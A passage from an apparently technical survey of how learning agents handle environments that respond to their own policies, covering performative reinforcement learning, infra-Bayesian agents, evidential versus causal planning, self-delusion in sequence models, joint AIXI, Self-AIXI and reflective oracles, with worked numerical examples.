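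Learners do not always converge. Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability, but a learner's updates push it away from that policy when it gets close. Softmax learners almost surely never converge in this problem. The paper also simulates ε-greedy learners playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the agent's probabilities, with a reward of 1 for a win and −10 for a loss. These learners cycled through the three actions in ever longer periods, and the share of rounds spent on each action did not seem to settle, though the paper does not prove this.

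### Performative reinforcement learning

Machine-learning researchers reached the same problem from another direction. A recommender system changes its users' habits, so the data it was trained on no longer describe them. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, let M(π) be the MDP that results when a learner deploys policy π, and distinguish two goals:

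- A policy is performatively optimal if it has the highest value in the MDP it brings about.
- A policy π is performatively stable if no other policy has a higher value in M(π).

Performative stability is essentially ratifiability. If every action π takes is best in M(π), assuming π is followed afterwards, then π satisfies the Bellman equation of M(π) and is optimal there. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is therefore performatively optimal and two-boxing is performatively stable.

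The obvious procedure is repeated retraining, which means deploying a policy, observing the MDP it causes, computing the best policy for that MDP, and deploying that policy next. This leads to two-boxing after one round in Newcomb's problem, but it can switch between the two cities forever in Death in Damascus.

To guarantee convergence, Mandal and colleagues assume that the environment responds smoothly. Let d(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. When d changes by some distance, the rewards may change by at most ε_r times that distance, and the transition probabilities by at most ε_p times it. The learner also subtracts (λ/2)‖d‖² from its total reward, which favours spreading its visits over states and actions. With S states, retraining converges to a stable policy for this modified objective if

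λ > 12 · S^(3/2) · (2ε_r + 5S·ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

Under this condition each round of retraining shrinks the distance to the stable solution by a fixed factor.

For 10 states, γ = 0.9 and ε_r = ε_p = 0.001, the condition requires λ to exceed about 197,000, although the total discounted reward is at most 10. The learner's objective would then be almost entirely to spread its visits. In practice, a much smaller λ can be enough. In the paper's gridworld, one agent steers and others may override it in response to its policy. With λ = 1, retraining converged when their response was smooth but not when it was abrupt. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) extends the analysis to environments that also depend on their own previous state. The goal is still a stable policy.

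More recent algorithms aim for the optimal policy by following the slope of V(π), which includes the environment's response. In Newcomb's problem, that slope is 999,000 in the direction of one-boxing, while ordinary methods compute a slope of −1,000. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the slope by comparing the values of nearby policies. They prove convergence to a performatively optimal policy in polynomial time when the objective includes a bonus for randomness. The proof requires a smooth response from the environment, a minimum frequency of visits to every state, and a bonus large enough to outweigh the environment's shifts. Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, prove convergence to performatively optimal policies for softmax policies, with or without such a bonus.

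If the environment responds abruptly, there may be no stable policy. Suppose Death goes to whichever city the agent is more likely to visit, and to Damascus if the two are equally likely. Whatever the agent's policy, it would do better against Death's choice by always going to the other city. The agent can instead draw a new policy for each trip, going to Aleppo with probability 0.51 on half of its trips and 0.49 on the rest. Death is then in each city half the time. The agent earns 4.9 on average, and no fixed policy would earn more than 5 if Death's choices stayed the same. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, in supervised learning, standard online algorithms produce stable mixtures of this kind, however abruptly the data respond.

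In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) proves that this result does not carry over fully to sequential problems. In his counterexample, an agent must survive a chain of steps, choosing between two actions at each. In one version of the chain, action 1 is safe and action 2 is risky, and in the other the roles are swapped. The environment is whichever version the deployed policy is less likely to survive. With ten steps and a 20% risk, an agent that tosses a coin at every step survives with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If the two versions occur equally often, always taking action 1 survives with probability ½(1 + 0.8¹⁰), or about 0.55. No mixture of policies removes this kind of advantage, yet changing the coin-tossing policy at any single step gains nothing, because both actions are equally good on average.

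Mandal therefore separates two kinds of stability. A mixture is globally stable if no other policy would do better in the environments the mixture brings about. It is locally stable if no policy looks better when each change of action is weighted by how often the deployed policies visit the state where it occurs. He gives an algorithm that approaches local stability however the environment responds. For 10 states, 2 actions and γ = 0.9, his bound on the remaining advantage after a million deployments is about 0.19, where values can reach 10.

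For global stability he assumes that all transition probabilities stay within a distance ε_P of a fixed reference. The remaining advantage is then at most γε_P/(1 − γ)³, which is 0.9 for γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.001. He also proves a lower bound proportional to ε_P, but only for learners with limited data. For unlimited data, the chain example gives a lower bound proportional to ε_P².

Neither kind of stability guarantees high reward. In the repeated Newcomb problem, if a mixture of policies one-boxes with average probability p, switching to two-boxing appears to increase reward by 1,000p. The only exactly stable mixture therefore always two-boxes, and it earns 1,000 per round when 1,000,000 was possible.

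### Policy dependence as a worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator with the pseudonym Diffractor developed, expresses policy dependence using ordinary environments. Its hypotheses are sets of environments, and a policy's value under a hypothesis is its value in the worst environment of the set:

V(π) = min_ν V_ν^π

Each ν in the set responds only to actions. But one can picture an adversary called Murphy who looks at the policy before choosing ν, as *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Kosoy, 2020) explains. So the environment the agent meets can depend on its policy.

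The "Nirvana trick" makes Murphy choose the environment that belongs to the agent's policy. For each deterministic policy ρ, the set contains an environment that behaves like ν_ρ as long as the agent acts as ρ would. At the first deviation, it gives infinite reward, called Nirvana, and the history ends. This reverses the threat in the dogmatic prior. For a single round of Newcomb's problem, the set has two members:

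| Agent's action | Environment that predicts one-boxing | Environment that predicts two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 1,000,000 | infinite | 1,000,000 |
| Two-box | infinite | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Murphy wants the reward to be low, so he avoids wrong predictions, and the agent one-boxes. Neither environment depends on the policy.

The theory also repairs step-by-step planning by changing how the agent updates. After an observation, a Bayesian agent drops the branches that did not occur, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent keeps their expected reward as a constant. Suppose the coin in counterfactual mugging shows heads. In the environment that predicts payment, the constant for the tails branch is ½ × 10,000 = 5,000. If the agent pays, its total there is 5,000 − 50 = 4,950, and the environment that predicts refusal gives Nirvana. If it refuses, the worst case is 0, so it pays,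 as the best policy requires.

Infinite rewards are awkward for a theory of learning. *Belief functions and decision theory* considers a reward of 1 at every later step instead, but this is too weak if the wrong prediction concerns an event that is very unlikely or far in the future, because Murphy then gains more from the misprediction than he loses from the small chance of Nirvana. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* uses missing probability. The hidden state stores the predicted policy, and if the agent's action contradicts it, no next state follows. The agent minimises its worst-case expected loss, and missing probability adds no loss, so a contradiction counts as the best possible outcome. For AIXI, however, missing probability gives a reward of 0, the lowest possible.

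The encoding fails if the agent never reaches the history at which it would refute the prediction. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if the agent would one-box on seeing it full. A good policy is to one-box if the large box is full and two-box if it is empty, which should earn 1,000,000. But Murphy can choose the environment where the predictor expects two-boxing in both cases. The large box is then empty, so the agent two-boxes as predicted and gets 1,000. Because it never sees the large box full, it never contradicts the prediction.

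*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* calls the missing condition pseudocausality. A problem violates it if, for every optimal policy, some worse policy differs from the optimal one only in situations that never occur under the worse policy. If pseudocausality holds, policies that become optimal for the encoded problem as discounting vanishes also become optimal for the original problem.

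A little noise in the predictor can help. Suppose that when it expects two-boxing, it fills the large box by mistake with probability 0.01. Over 500 rounds, the chance that the agent never sees a full box is below 1%, so Murphy can no longer rely on the wrong prediction. With enough rounds, one-boxing on a full box becomes optimal in the encoding too.

The construction takes the whole family ν_π as given. It translates a known kind of policy dependence into a set of ordinary environments, but someone still has to specify how the world responds to each policy or include enough candidates among the agent's hypotheses.

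### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026) describes the first implementation of such an agent, for problems with a single state. The agent's belief is a finite set of evaluators, each consisting of a weighted probability distribution and a constant. The agent can average over hypotheses using prior weights, or consider only the worst one, without weights. At each step it evaluates a grid of policies, including random ones, and draws an action from the policy with the best worst case.

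In the Newcomb test, the transparent box contains $1, and the opaque box contains $10 if the predictor predicts one-boxing and nothing otherwise. A predictor with accuracy α reads the policy's probability p of one-boxing and predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The derivative of expected reward with respect to p is 10(2α − 1) − 1, so one-boxing is better if α exceeds 0.55. In simulations of 1,000 episodes for each accuracy, the agent always found the best policy. With a perfect predictor, it earned $10 per episode, compared with the $1 it would have earned by two-boxing.

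This result is limited evidence for infra-Bayesianism. The programmers gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the formula that links prediction to policy, so it had nothing to learn. Its model computed each policy's reward directly, without the Nirvana construction. Any agent that searches over policies with the same model would do as well.

The other tests concern uncertainty in environments that do not depend on the policy. In one, arm 1 of a bandit gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities may change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of 0.4 and loses at most 0.3 per step compared with the better arm. Always pulling arm 1 can lose 0.5. The classical agents in the comparison had priors concentrated on a corner of the allowed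 range, and some of these priors favoured arm 1. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2.

In another test, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In "risky" worlds, the 0.7 arm occasionally gives −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Its prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
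|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does much better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with a correct prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution leads to high regret. Each pull of the worse arm there adds 0.4 to its regret, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls. According to the paper, the agent's regret still grows linearly, and problems with more than one step remain for future work.

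## Actions as inputs or as evidence

If the world responds to an agent's policy, or helped to shape it, the agent's actions carry information about the world. An agent can represent this information by assigning probabilities to its actions as well as its percepts, so that its belief is a joint distribution over histories. But in Hutter's theory, an action is only an input and has no probability.

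### Updating on one's own action

The robot in the earlier example may have a worn motor. Its moves succeed with probability 0.9 if the motor is sound and 0.3 if it is worn. With actions as inputs, one successful move raised the weight on the hypothesis that the motor is sound from ½ to 0.75.

Now suppose the robot also believes that restless robots wear out their motors. It expects a robot with a worn motor to move at this point with probability 0.8, and a robot with a sound motor with probability 0.2. After a successful move, the weight of the sound motor is

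½ · 0.2 · 0.9 / (½ · 0.2 · 0.9 + ½ · 0.8 · 0.3) = 0.43

The robot trusts its motor less than before, although the move worked. The probability of success it predicts before moving also depends on how it treats the action. It is 0.6 if the action is an input, and 0.2 · 0.9 + 0.8 · 0.3 = 0.42 if the action is evidence.

The right answer depends on why the robot moved. If it moved because of the restlessness that wears out motors, 0.43 is correct. If its planner would have chosen the same move with either motor, the probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 are wrong for this robot, and 0.75 is correct.

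A joint belief makes no difference if the agent's beliefs about its policy and its environment are independent. Wyeth and Hutter show this by giving each pair of policy and environment the weight ω_π · w_ν. The mixture then splits into two factors:

Σ ω_π · w_ν · π(a‖e) · ν(e‖a) = (Σ ω_π · π(a‖e)) · (Σ w_ν · ν(e‖a))

The factor for the actions cancels from the posterior over environments, as it does when the policy is known. Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own actions, assumes this independence.

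Without independence, the weights depend on the action the agent is considering. The agent's belief is then no longer a fixed average of environments, so value is no longer linear and the agent may choose a dominated policy.

### Three ways to plan with a joint belief

Everitt and colleagues describe the agent's belief with a hidden state s, which can contain facts about the agent that the agent cannot see:

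P(s, a₁e₁ … aₜeₜ) = P(s) · ∏ₖ₌₁ᵗ P(aₖ | s, hₖ) · P(eₖ | s, hₖaₖ)

Treating actions as evidence requires a belief P that gives every action positive probability after every possible history, because an agent cannot condition on an action it considers impossible. The agent's actual policy is deterministic, so P never exactly matches how the agent chooses actions. This mismatch is treated as acceptable because P is a model for planning and does not generate the history.

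An agent with a fixed lifetime and utility u(e) for each percept values an action by

V^π(hₜaₜ) = Σ_e p(e) · (u(e) + V^π(hₜaₜe))

where the value after hₜaₜe assumes that the agent follows π. Everitt and colleagues consider three choices for p(e):

| Theory | p(e) | Evidence about the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Σ_s P(s \| hₜ) · P(e \| s, hₜaₜ) | the history |
| Action-evidential | Σ_s P(s \| hₜaₜ) · P(e \| s, hₜaₜ) | the history and the next action |
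| Policy-evidential | P(e \| hₜaₜ, later actions agree with π) | the history, the next action and the planned later actions |

The causal formula is P(e | hₜ, do(aₜ)) in Judea Pearl's notation. The operator "do" sets the action from outside and deletes the factor P(aₜ | s, hₜ), so the action is not evidence about s. A policy-causal theory would be identical to the causal one. If the agent sets its later actions from outside, the probabilities of the later percepts sum to 1, so those actions do not change the probability of the present percept, as the chronological condition requires.

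In all three theories, past actions are evidence. A causal robot expects its move to succeed with probability 0.6, but after a successful move it gives the sound motor a weight of 0.43, as an evidential robot does.

### The kitten and the doctor

In the toxoplasmosis problem, half of all agents have a parasite that makes them ill and also attracts them to cats. Illness has utility −10, and petting a kitten has utility 1. Agents with the parasite pet the kitten with probability 0.8, and healthy agents do so with probability 0.2. For an evidential agent, petting raises the probability of the parasite to 0.8 and not petting lowers it to 0.2. Petting is then worth −7 and not petting is worth −2, so the agent does not pet the kitten. A causal agent keeps the probability at 0.5 and gets −4 for petting and −5 for not petting, so it pets the kitten. Philosophers call this problem the smoking lesion,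 but Everitt and colleagues avoid that name because smoking does cause cancer.

In the sequential version, the agent can first see a doctor, who removes the parasite at a cost of 4. If it doesn't, it meets a kitten with probability 0.2 if it has the parasite and with certainty if it is healthy. Everitt and colleagues calculate the evidential values, and the causal values follow from the same model:

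| Theory | Probability of illness without the doctor | Value without the doctor | Value with the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0.50 | −4.4 | −4 |
| Action-evidential | 0.43 | −4.3 | −4 |
| Policy-evidential | 0.35 | −3.5 | −4 |

The causal agent plans to pet any kitten it meets, which adds 0.6 to its value. The action-evidential agent assigns probability 0.4 to meeting no kitten, in which case it certainly has the parasite. If it does meet one, it will not pet it, which lowers the probability that it has the parasite to 1/21. Its total probability of having the parasite is therefore 0.4 + 0.6/21, or about 0.43. Both agents see the doctor.

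The policy-evidential agent skips the doctor. Everitt and colleagues explain that it takes its resolve not to pet a kitten as evidence of health from the start. But the probability of illness comes out at 0.35 because their model includes an action at the second step even when there is no kitten, and gives each of the two options probability ½. Requiring this idle action to agree with the policy halves the weight of the histories without a kitten, in which the agent is always ill. Without the idle action, the probability of illness is 0.51, and the policy-evidential agent sees the doctor too. To match the informal explanation, the agent would have to condition on what it would do if it met a kitten. The probability of the parasite would then be 0.2, and skipping the doctor would be worth −2.

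### Refusing to look

Another of their examples is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look into the opaque box for free before choosing. The predictor is right 99% of the time. For an action-evidential agent, one-boxing without looking is worth $990,000, because the choice is evidence that the box is full. Once the agent has seen the contents, its choice is no longer evidence about them, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. Looking is therefore worth only $501,000, so the agent refuses to look.

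The policy-evidential agent also values the plan "look, then one-box" at $990,000. But it knows that it would abandon this plan after looking, so it too refuses to look. The causal agent takes both boxes whether or not it looks, and is indifferent to looking. In an ordinary environment, free information never lowers the optimal value, because the agent can ignore it.

Everitt and colleagues judge decision theories by the utility they earn, and they endorse neither the evidential nor the causal theory because evidential agents lose in the toxoplasmosis problem and causal agents lose in Newcomb's problem. The causal theory also needs more than a distribution over histories. Merging all hidden states into one leaves the probability of every history and the evidential values unchanged, but it makes the causal agent behave like the action-evidential one. Someone therefore has to decide which uncertainty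 belongs in the hidden state, and Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for this.

Meulemans and colleagues defend evidential reasoning for agents that meet similar agents. Suppose two copies of a program play a single round of the earlier game, in which mutual cooperation gives each a reward of 0.6 and mutual defection gives each 0.2. Defecting is better against any fixed action of the other copy, so a causal agent defects and gets 0.2. An evidential agent expects its copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates and gets 0.6. The argument seems stronger here than for the kitten, because both copies reach the same conclusion however carefully they deliberate, whereas careful planning can break the link between a parasite and a fondness for cats.

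### The Bayesian control rule

A designer may have a good controller for each of several environments without knowing which one the machine will face. Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, look for the best way to combine these controllers. The obvious method treats each pair m of environment and controller as a joint distribution over histories and averages the pairs with Bayesian weights, but the resulting mixture then updates on actions it drew at random from itself.

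Ortega and Braun compare this to a statistician who draws a data point from her own model. She learns nothing new from it about the source she is studying. But if she sends the data point to the source and the source responds, the response is evidence, and she needs to know what she sent to interpret it.

Their Bayesian control rule therefore treats every past action as an intervention and drops its probability from the update:

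w(m | hₜ) ∝ P(m) · ∏ₖ P(eₖ | m, hₖaₖ)

P(aₜ | hₜ) = Σ_m w(m | hₜ) · P(aₜ | m, hₜ)

where the product runs over all past steps. These weights are the same as the posterior weights in Hutter's theory, so the robot with the possibly worn motor gets 0.75 again. To act, the machine draws a pair m according to the weights and takes the action its controller recommends. This is Thompson sampling with a new draw at every step.

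Ortega and Braun prove that, for finitely many pairs, the rule converges to the right controller under two conditions. First, the evidence for and against each pair must stay within a fixed distance of its expected value, a condition they liken to ergodicity. Second, if two pairs make the same predictions while the right controller is acting, their controllers must eventually agree. The hole in the doorway violates the second condition. If the hole is real, the right controller stays in room A, where both hypotheses predict the same percepts, but the controller for the open doorway would walk into the hole.

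In simulations with ten-armed bandits, the rule eventually did as well as Gittins indices, a method that plans exploration optimally in advance, though it received less reward in the early rounds.

Ortega and Braun also explain why ordinary decision theory doesn't need the distinction. The decision maker picks one policy, which amounts to giving it probability 1, and conditioning on an event of probability 1 has the same effect as intervening. The distinction matters when a model assigns its actions probabilities below 1 and then samples from them.

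### Self-delusion in sequence models

Language models work this way, since they learn to predict recorded text and then produce text by sampling from their predictions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) uses an example of two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, to show what can go wrong. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. In the records, the expert opens each box half the time and always gets the prize. A model that learns from these records, without the expert's knowledge, opens a box at random when it chooses for itself and predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is ½. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

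Dividing out the action probabilities, as in the earlier conversion from joint distributions to environments, does not help. It yields an environment in which both boxes contain a prize. The correct prediction requires the hidden location θ:

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(θ) · P(prize | θ, a) = ½

It also requires knowing that the prize's location influenced the expert's choice. If opening a box put the prize there, the records would look the same but the answer would be 1.

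Delusions can persist for many steps. In a bandit with five arms, the best arm gives a reward with probability 0.75 and each other arm with probability 0.25. The expert picks the best arm with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. If a model of this expert pulls an arm and gets no reward, it should divide the odds that this arm is best, compared with any other arm, by 3. But if the model counts its own choice as the expert's, it also multiplies the odds by 6, so every failure doubles them. After one failed pull, the probability that the arm is best rises from 0.2 to 0.33, whereas it falls to 0.08 if the model treats its choice as an intervention.

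Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each method. With conditioning, the agent settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs, and in one of these it pulled that arm 19 times and received five rewards. With intervention, the agent ended up mostly pulling the best arm in all three runs.

In a language model, the hidden variable is whatever the writers of the training text knew but did not write down. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a model that guesses that someone called Maxwell wrote a certain paper. In the training text, such statements usually come from people who had checked, so once the model has written its guess, it continues as if Maxwell were the author. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm where the text already reveals most of the hidden information.

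Ortega and colleagues propose to fix the problem during training. The model chooses its own action, and the history continues from there. An expert who can see the hidden variable then reveals what they would have done, and the training penalises the model for giving that action a low probability. Since the model's own actions never depended on the hidden variable, it learns not to infer anything about the variable from them. Ortega and colleagues prove that this produces the intervened probabilities if the model can represent them. But the expert has to be present during training, because a recording doesn't show what would have followed a different action, and another recording with that action may come from a case with a different hidden variable. They left learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

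### Tests on trained models

Douglas and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on a padlock with 15 switches. The first ten digits of the code never changed. The last five varied from game to game, and only the experts in the training data knew them. As the theory predicts, the model overestimated the chance that its own guesses would open the lock. Retraining on games the model had played itself reduced the relative entropy between its predictions and the true chance of success from 1.39 to 0.18. The success rate hardly changed (from 16.3% to 17.1%), so the model mainly became better at predicting its failures.

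They also describe a delusion about future actions. A player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Choosing three diamonds always wins, choosing a heart first wins with probability ½, and any other sequence loses. Among random players, only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win. A model of these players that acts as winners do therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, although after starting with one it would always play the other two. Repeatedly retraining the model on its own wins raises the probability that it starts with a diamond to ½, then ⅔, and eventually towards 1. The same problem arises when AIQI learns from another policy's histories.

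Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how language models react to errors in their own earlier answers. At each turn the model looked up a number in a list and added it to a running total. The researchers replaced some of its earlier answers with wrong ones. The more they replaced, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even for models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect after an error-free history. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models can still keep a simpler counter, adding only 1 at each step, where they fail to keep the running total.

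This experiment tests self-delusion only indirectly. The list was in plain view, so the only hidden fact the errors could seem to reveal was how reliable the writer of the answers was. A model that imitates this writer when continuing the text will make more errors.

To treat its outputs as interventions, a model would have to distinguish them from other text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply. The model then called the word an accident, but it accepted the word as intended if the researchers had also planted the concept in its internal activations before that word. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that language models recognise and react to their own output after post-training. A model that recognises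 its outputs may still treat them as evidence.

### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter study what happens to AIXI if its universal mixture covers actions as well as percepts. Their joint AIXI uses

ξ_U(a₁e₁ … aₜeₜ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · νᵢ(a₁e₁ … aₜeₜ)

where the sum runs over all joint semimeasures on histories that some program can approximate from below. The agent predicts the next percept with ξ_U(e | ha) and maximises expected reward under these predictions. After history h and action a, the weight of νᵢ is

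wᵢ · νᵢ(ha) / ξ_U(ha)

The printed formula omits the prior weight wᵢ, which the derivation requires. A semimeasure that predicts the agent's actions well gains influence over the predicted percepts, so joint AIXI is an action-evidential agent. It does not condition on the actions it plans to take later.

The merging theorem also applies to joint beliefs, but the grain of truth must then include the agent's own policy. Joint AIXI does not draw its actions from ξ_U, and its policy may not be in the class. Wyeth and Hutter therefore ask how well the mixture predicts percepts when an adversary chooses the actions.

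Wyeth and Hutter's test case is an environment that returns each action, 0 or 1, as the reward. AIXI's ordinary mixture learns this environment whatever the actions are, by the earlier bound on prediction errors. For ξ_U, they adapt a theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane to show that, for some sequence of actions, the probability ξ_U gives to the correct next percept does not converge to 1, and the product of these probabilities tends to 0. This sequence cannot be computable, because the whole history would then be computable and ξ_U would learn it.

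Normalising the mixture changes the result. Wyeth and Hutter prove that in every deterministic environment of AIXI's class, the normalised probability of the correct percept tends to 1 for every sequence of actions, as long as percepts keep arriving.

Together, the two theorems show that in the copying environment ξ_U learns which percept would come next but keeps giving weight to the possibility that none will. Suppose ξ_U gives the correct percept probability 0.6 and the wrong one 0.001. The normalised probability of the correct percept is then 0.998. This can tend to 1 only if the probability of the wrong percept tends to 0, so the shortfall in ξ_U is probability assigned to neither percept.

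The positive theorem gives no rate of convergence, unlike the bound for the ordinary mixture. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the theorem extends to random environments, but the question is still open.

They also consider a mixture that converts each νᵢ into an environment before averaging and updates the weights on percepts alone. Up to a constant factor, this mixture gives every string of percepts at least as much probability as joint AIXI's mixture and the ordinary mixture do, so it learns the copying environment.

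It is still unknown how joint AIXI behaves when it chooses its own actions. The negative theorem needs a particular uncomputable sequence of actions, which joint AIXI may never produce. The positive theorem holds for any actions the agent might choose, but only for the normalised mixture in deterministic environments, and it covers only predictions of the percepts that follow those actions. If the agent always played 0 in the copying environment, it would learn to predict a reward of 0, but the theorem would not guarantee that it learned what playing 1 would earn.

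## Agents that predict their own policy

Joint AIXI assigns probabilities to its own actions but ignores them when it plans. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that uses predictions of its own behaviour in place of a plan. They had in mind game-playing programs such as MuZero, which search ahead for good moves, train a network to predict what the search will find, and use that network to guide later searches.

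### Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI has two mixtures. One is the usual mixture ξ over environments. The other, ζ, averages over a class of policies:

ζ(a | h) = Σ_π ω(π | h) · π(a | h)

After each action a, the agent multiplies the weight of every policy π by π(a | h)/ζ(a | h). It chooses its actions by the rule

π_S(h) = argmax_a Q(h, a)

where Q(h, a) is the expected discounted reward in ξ if the agent takes action a now and then behaves as ζ predicts. AIXI maximises at every future step, but Self-AIXI maximises only over the next action. That action is at least as good as what ζ predicted, and once it is part of the history, ζ learns to expect such improvements.

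Predictions made after action a should take a into account, but the printed formula for Q uses the policy weights from before the action. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) consider this a mistake.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI. On the histories that Self-AIXI produces, the expected difference between the optimal value under ξ and Self-AIXI's own value under ξ tends to zero. The theorem assumes geometric discounting, a true environment with positive weight in ξ, and two things about the agent itself:

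- The policy π_S has positive weight in ζ.
- The agent is "sensible off-policy". Let Δ be the amount by which the value of following ζ falls short of the optimal value. From some step on, the expected Δ after the worst action must be at most 1 + α times the expected Δ after the action the agent takes, for some α with 1 + α < 1/γ.

By the first assumption, ζ's predictions converge to the agent's real behaviour. The gain from improving a single action on ζ therefore falls below any β > 0. The second assumption limits how much larger the shortfall can be one step later, and adding up the discounted gaps gives an expected shortfall of at most

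β / (1 − γ(1 + α))

With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, this is about 18β.

The theorem guarantees only the performance that AIXI achieves, so Self-AIXI, like AIXI, may stop exploring too early. In experiments with a simple predictor, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three of five environments and tied in the other two.

### When one step is not enough

The earlier game with diamonds and hearts, where three diamonds always win and a first heart wins half the time, shows what the second assumption excludes. Suppose Self-AIXI knows the rules and plays the game repeatedly, and its policy mixture contains two candidates. The first always starts with a heart, but would follow a first diamond with two more. The second, an explorer, starts with a diamond 1% of the time and then chooses at random.

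Starting with a diamond would rule out the first candidate, so the agent would conclude that it is the explorer, with a ¼ chance of winning. Starting with a heart gives a ½ chance, so it does that in every game. After a first diamond, one-step maximisation would make it choose two more. Its real policy is therefore the first candidate, and the policy mixture has a grain of truth. The agent predicts its own play almost perfectly but wins only half its games, when it could win them all. With γ = 0.9, the shortfall after a diamond is about 1.56 times the shortfall after a heart, while the assumption allows a factor of at most 1.11.

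Catt and colleagues conjectured that only exotic classes violate the assumption. Meulemans and colleagues disproved this by using a construction like the dogmatic prior to show that, for some universal machine and some computable environment, Self-AIXI does not converge to the Bayes-optimal policy. The same holds for agents that plan any fixed number of steps before relying on their self-model. If the number of planning steps grows without limit, such agents converge even without the assumption.

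Self-AIXI also remains outside its environment. Its actions change only the weights of policies, and its percepts change only the weights of environments. If restless robots wear out their motors, Self-AIXI may learn that it is restless but will not infer anything about its motor from that. Meulemans and colleagues therefore still classify it as a decoupled agent.

### Why a grain of truth is hard to get

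Catt and colleagues did not construct a class of policies that contains π_S. Adding π_S to an existing class does not guarantee this, because the addition changes ζ and therefore the policy that maximises Q, and the class may not contain that new policy.

The same problem arises whenever learners have to predict each other. Suppose two players each consider every strategy that a program can compute in at most a million steps per move. The best response to a mixture of these strategies generally takes more than a million steps, so neither player's class contains the other's strategy. Allowing all computable strategies does not help, because the best response to a mixture of those is generally not computable. The class of all strategies contains the best responses, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give every member positive weight.

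Kalai and Lehrer, who posed the problem in 1993, gave a small class of strategies that solves it for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a chosen round or until anyone defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. A player who expects the other to defect at round 50 does best to defect at round 49, and the class contains that strategy too. For larger classes, most later results were proofs that the desired properties could not all hold at once.

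### Reflective oracles

An oracle is a hypothetical device that a program can consult for answers it could not compute itself. Benya Fallenstein and colleagues introduced reflective oracles in 2015. Given a program T, an input x and a number p, a reflective oracle answers whether T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p. T may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle answers "yes" if the probability is greater than p and "no" if it is smaller. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

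A program can query whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than ½, then output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no".

1. If the oracle always answers "yes", the program always outputs 0. Its probability of outputting 1 is then 0, and the answer was wrong.
2. If the oracle always answers "no", the program always outputs 1, and the answer was wrong again.
3. If the oracle answers "yes" with probability r, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. For any r below ½, this exceeds ½, so the oracle should always have said "yes". For any r above ½, it should always have said "no".
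4. At r = ½, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½. In this case the oracle may answer at random, so there is no contradiction.

If the program queries the oracle about 0.3 instead of ½, the oracle must answer "yes" with probability 0.7. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some oracle gives consistent answers to all queries at once.

A program might also run forever without output. The oracle then divides the missing probability among the possible outputs in a consistent but otherwise arbitrary way. This turns every semimeasure into a probability measure.

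With such an oracle, an agent can find any program's output probability by repeatedly halving the interval in which it lies. Ten queries locate it to within about 0.001. The oracle also deals with ties, which stop ordinary programs from computing AIXI's choices. To choose between actions α and β with values V(α) and V(β), the agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

½ · (1 + V(α) − V(β))

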